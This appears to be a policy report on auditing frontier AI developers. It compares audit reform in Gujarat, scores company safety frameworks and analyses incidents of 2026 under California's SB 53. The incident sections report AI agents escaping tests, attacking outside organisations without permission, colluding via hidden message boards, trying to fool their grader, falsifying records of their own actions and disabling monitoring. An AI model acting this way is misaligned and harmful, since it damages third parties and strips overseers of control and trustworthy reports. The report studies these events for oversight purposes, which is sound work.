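Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings under that system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reforms cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from finding better auditors.

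These results also give a rough idea of d, the chance in the residual-risk formula that checking finds a false claim and gets the problem corrected. If auditors reported only real violations, the old audits caught about 35 per cent of them and the reformed audits about 86 per cent. These figures would equal d if the regulator had every reported violation corrected.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly through cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent.

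The plants got all the reforms together, so nobody can say which had the most effect. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. According to J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015 (*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*), and the new rules also require somebody to double-check the auditors' work (*Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*).

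Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But the same conflict of interest exists under the Illinois law and the federal bill. Gujarat's experience suggests that Illinois's rules on financial ties may not be enough to remove it.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI. A pollution limit is a number, and a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. A second team could also repeat a test of a model's filters, but it couldn't so easily re-check a judgement that the filters are adequate. Gujarat's auditors could easily have found out the truth, while even an independent AI auditor may look carefully and still miss a hidden ability. The plants also had reason to fear their regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. An honest report might change a developer's behaviour much less if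 the worst penalty is $1 million.

Even so, re-checking looks worth adopting for the repeatable parts of an audit. If ten developers each had one audit a year, a 20 per cent rate would mean repeating two. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few qualified auditors and some have worked for the developers. But a regulator could choose at random from those with no conflict of interest.

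### What reading a framework can establish

Most outsiders never carry out an audit and have only the documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a careful reader can learn from them. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0 per cent, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100 per cent. Vague wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

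The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. They are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. A fairer comparison is a framework that copied any company's best existing provision on each criterion, which would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
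| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods from other industries without new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

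The ranking is now out of date, because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI has since been rewriting its own. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. But a study like this can reliably establish what a company has promised and whether the promise is specific enough that the company could break it.

Comparing documents over time can reveal more, even without inside access. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out. Outsiders could also see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, despite a commitment to share the results.

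Documents can't show whether a company keeps the promises that outsiders can't observe. Scores based on documents therefore rank a careless company that writes well above a careful one that writes little. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company gets credit for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Rankings therefore depend on which evidence is counted. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

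One reason for caution is that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, according to a study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Companies may try harder where the public can see the result, although they also have good reason to keep security measures secret. Few outsiders have checked compliance with the newer frameworks, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to the lack of standardised external audits.

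### Which risks need inside access

Different failures call for different checks. The table gives the lightest check that has a good chance of finding each one.

| What is wrong | Lightest check likely to find it |
|---|---|
| The developer never promised a safeguard, or promised it vaguely | Reading the framework |
| The developer skipped something it promised to publish | Comparing public documents |
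| The model treats groups differently, or its filters often fail | Sending it many queries |
| The developer left out bad test results | Reading internal test records |
| Staff ignore the framework, or use an unreleased model without safeguards | Records and interviews |
| The developer gives the auditor false evidence about the model | Access to the model's internals, and repeat tests by somebody else |
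| The model hides a dangerous ability | No reliable check yet, though permission to train the model helps |

Disclosure therefore works best on risks that come from weak or missing promises. But in a published report, a false claim about a safeguard can look the same as a true one. Outsiders with limited access face the same problem even after a serious incident, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents but could not query the main model involved.

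A regulator with a small budget should probably start with internal records. Reading test logs and minutes requires no new science, and it can expose selective reporting and ignored rules, which querying the model cannot reveal. Hidden abilities are harder to find and potentially more dangerous, and the sandbagging game suggests that today's auditors could miss them even with access to the model's internals. Until the methods improve, a test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that none exists, whoever ran the test, so developers should leave a larger safety margin.

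## How did the rules perform in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were training or testing them. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the best-known of these break-ins. Officials have since mostly used older laws, and the public has relied on what developers chose to publish.

### What happened, and how it came out

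In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

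Anthropic soon disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped from tests and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar escape.

Other incidents took much longer to come out. OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the incident until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

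*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two more cases. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. Agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, reportedly weeks after its leaders learned of it.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The table compares the Hugging Face attack with each kind, using the wording in AGORA's copy of the law.

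| Kind of incident | Why the attack did not clearly qualify |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | The agents were after another company's data, and the incident must result in "death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It must cause "death or bodily injury" |
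| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The incident in the third row matters most. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and their developer didn't notice for days. The attack was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but it injured nobody.

Legislators added the injury condition shortly before they passed the bill. An analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* identifies those categories as loss of control and access to model weights. Without that amendment, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

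The fourth row is less certain than it looks. Some of the agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The law's incident categories exclude deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Goyal and colleagues describe the exclusion more broadly, as covering behaviour in any evaluation.

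OpenAI had better arguments than that exclusion. The agents were trying to fool the program that graded the test, and they showed no sign of trying to deceive human overseers. It is also debatable whether falsified test records made a disaster on the law's scale materially more likely. Agents that can cooperate in an attack and disguise what they did are surely more dangerous than agents that can't, so the state could have argued that this category applied. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state instead concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

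### METR's six days at OpenAI

Only one outside group investigated the attack from inside OpenAI. It consisted of two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.
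- They agreed in advance to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, about whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.
- They could not send queries to the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model.
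- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that, apart from redactions the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The agreement left out the questions a regulator would probably ask first. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's plans to fix the problem or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

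About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were working on a test, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found each other in the process. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

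METR also corrected the first account of the agents' motive, concluding that they were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked. The Decoder had reported, from OpenAI's early statements, that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test. A developer that believed that report might only hide the answers better, when it also needed to remove the impossible tasks.

The findings improved greatly when OpenAI gave the investigators more data. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. The agents in the larger set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board, but the investigators had only a little over 90 per cent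 of that activity because the transcripts had gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data, which it had no obligation to do. If it had stopped after the two days it originally planned, the public would have a much weaker report.

The investigators were not entirely independent either. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also depends on developers for future invitations, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on factories for future fees. The investigators write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some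 of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### How officials and OpenAI responded

On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has not yet used these powers against OpenAI or Anthropic, though it may open formal proceedings this month or next.

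A recall would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never released the main model involved. The AI Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research before they reach the market. The Commission would have a firmer basis for acting on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Cornelißen reports that the Commission did receive an incident report from OpenAI about the Austrian wiki. The spokesman would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

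In August OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

This wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" would also cover some near misses. But it describes a duty to monitor, which helps officials only if the developer must also report what it finds. The wording is also limited to third parties. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had disabled its monitoring, and the proposed wording would not cover a similar incident if it affected no other organisation.

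Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Pho. The bill would have required reasonable care and, from 2026, annual audits, so OpenAI would have faced more scrutiny in the year of the attack. It is much less clear that the added scrutiny would have prevented the attack.

California has apparently not amended SB 53's definition since, although the governor's expert panel has recommended wider incident reporting.

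Federal officials have also turned to general law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The FTC has apparently not brought a case against either company over the incidents.

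### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

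The complaint relies on two laws much older than frontier AI. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public when it promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests. The second law covers public nuisances, which are conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to everyone with a computer on the internet outweighs the testing's social value.

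The complaint's caption cites only these two laws, but some of its allegations resemble violations of SB 53's rules on misleading statements and on following published frameworks. The state may be able to use SB 53 indirectly, because violating another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the competition law.

The fines would be small even if a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant and has named two OpenAI entities, so the total would be 700 × $2,500 × 2 = $3.5 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring safe development and testing. These remedies could cost the company far more than the fines, and they are not part of SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

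OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that its effort to deal with the problem has been "extensive and transparent". No court has ruled on the claims.

Four non-profit groups had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders rather than damages. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

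### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Arguably, the system worked well enough without SB 53. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended, and later let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In September it published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The attorney general could issue a subpoena and sue even if no one had died. A report under SB 53 would have added little to public knowledge because it would have been confidential.

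The other incidents weaken this case considerably. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Developers were slower to disclose incidents that the victim had not noticed. Reuters reports that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain undisclosed.

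The complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing when OpenAI, by its own account to the state, lost control of its agents. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. But the state could not examine them properly. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more than the state did, on condition that OpenAI could redact what they published.

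General law therefore worked reasonably well for responding to an attack that everyone knew about, but badly for finding the others. A reporting duty would help most with incidents that the victims haven't noticed. California could get much of the benefit by requiring developers to report loss of control even when it causes no injury, and to report unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It should also require developers to tell the victim, which SB 53 does not do. The Australian government, for example, would not have learned about the problem with its health portal from a confidential report to California officials.

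### What might an audit have caught?

Some of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack existed well before July. OpenAI's agents shared a software store that did not keep its users apart, and agents had used improvised message boards since May. OpenAI says a model first gained administrator access to the store on 26 June. An auditor checking whether the agents were isolated could have found the shared store at any time. The auditor could also have asked who was watching the tests and what they did about warnings. According to the attorney general, OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks.

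Finding the message boards would have depended more on timing. They appeared about two months before the attack, so an annual audit at a random time would have had about a one in six chance of falling in that period. An auditor with continuous access, as at Brundage and colleagues' AAL-3, would have had the full two months to find them.

An auditor might have found the agents' messages by reading a random sample of transcripts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the main message board made up 4 per cent, and a sample of 50 transcripts would have had an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. The auditor would still have had to notice the messages in transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens.

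An audit limited to compliance, like the one Illinois will require, would have helped less. It would have exposed the faulty isolation only if OpenAI's framework had promised isolation and the auditor had tested it. The Illinois law doesn't clearly let auditors test systems.

Even a very thorough auditor would probably not have predicted the attack. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw, and tests of one agent at a time could not have shown that hundreds would organise themselves, assign each other work and take risks for the group. But the auditor could have recommended separating the agents and cutting off their route to the internet without foreseeing any of this. OpenAI would then have had to act on the advice, which could have meant pausing its tests.
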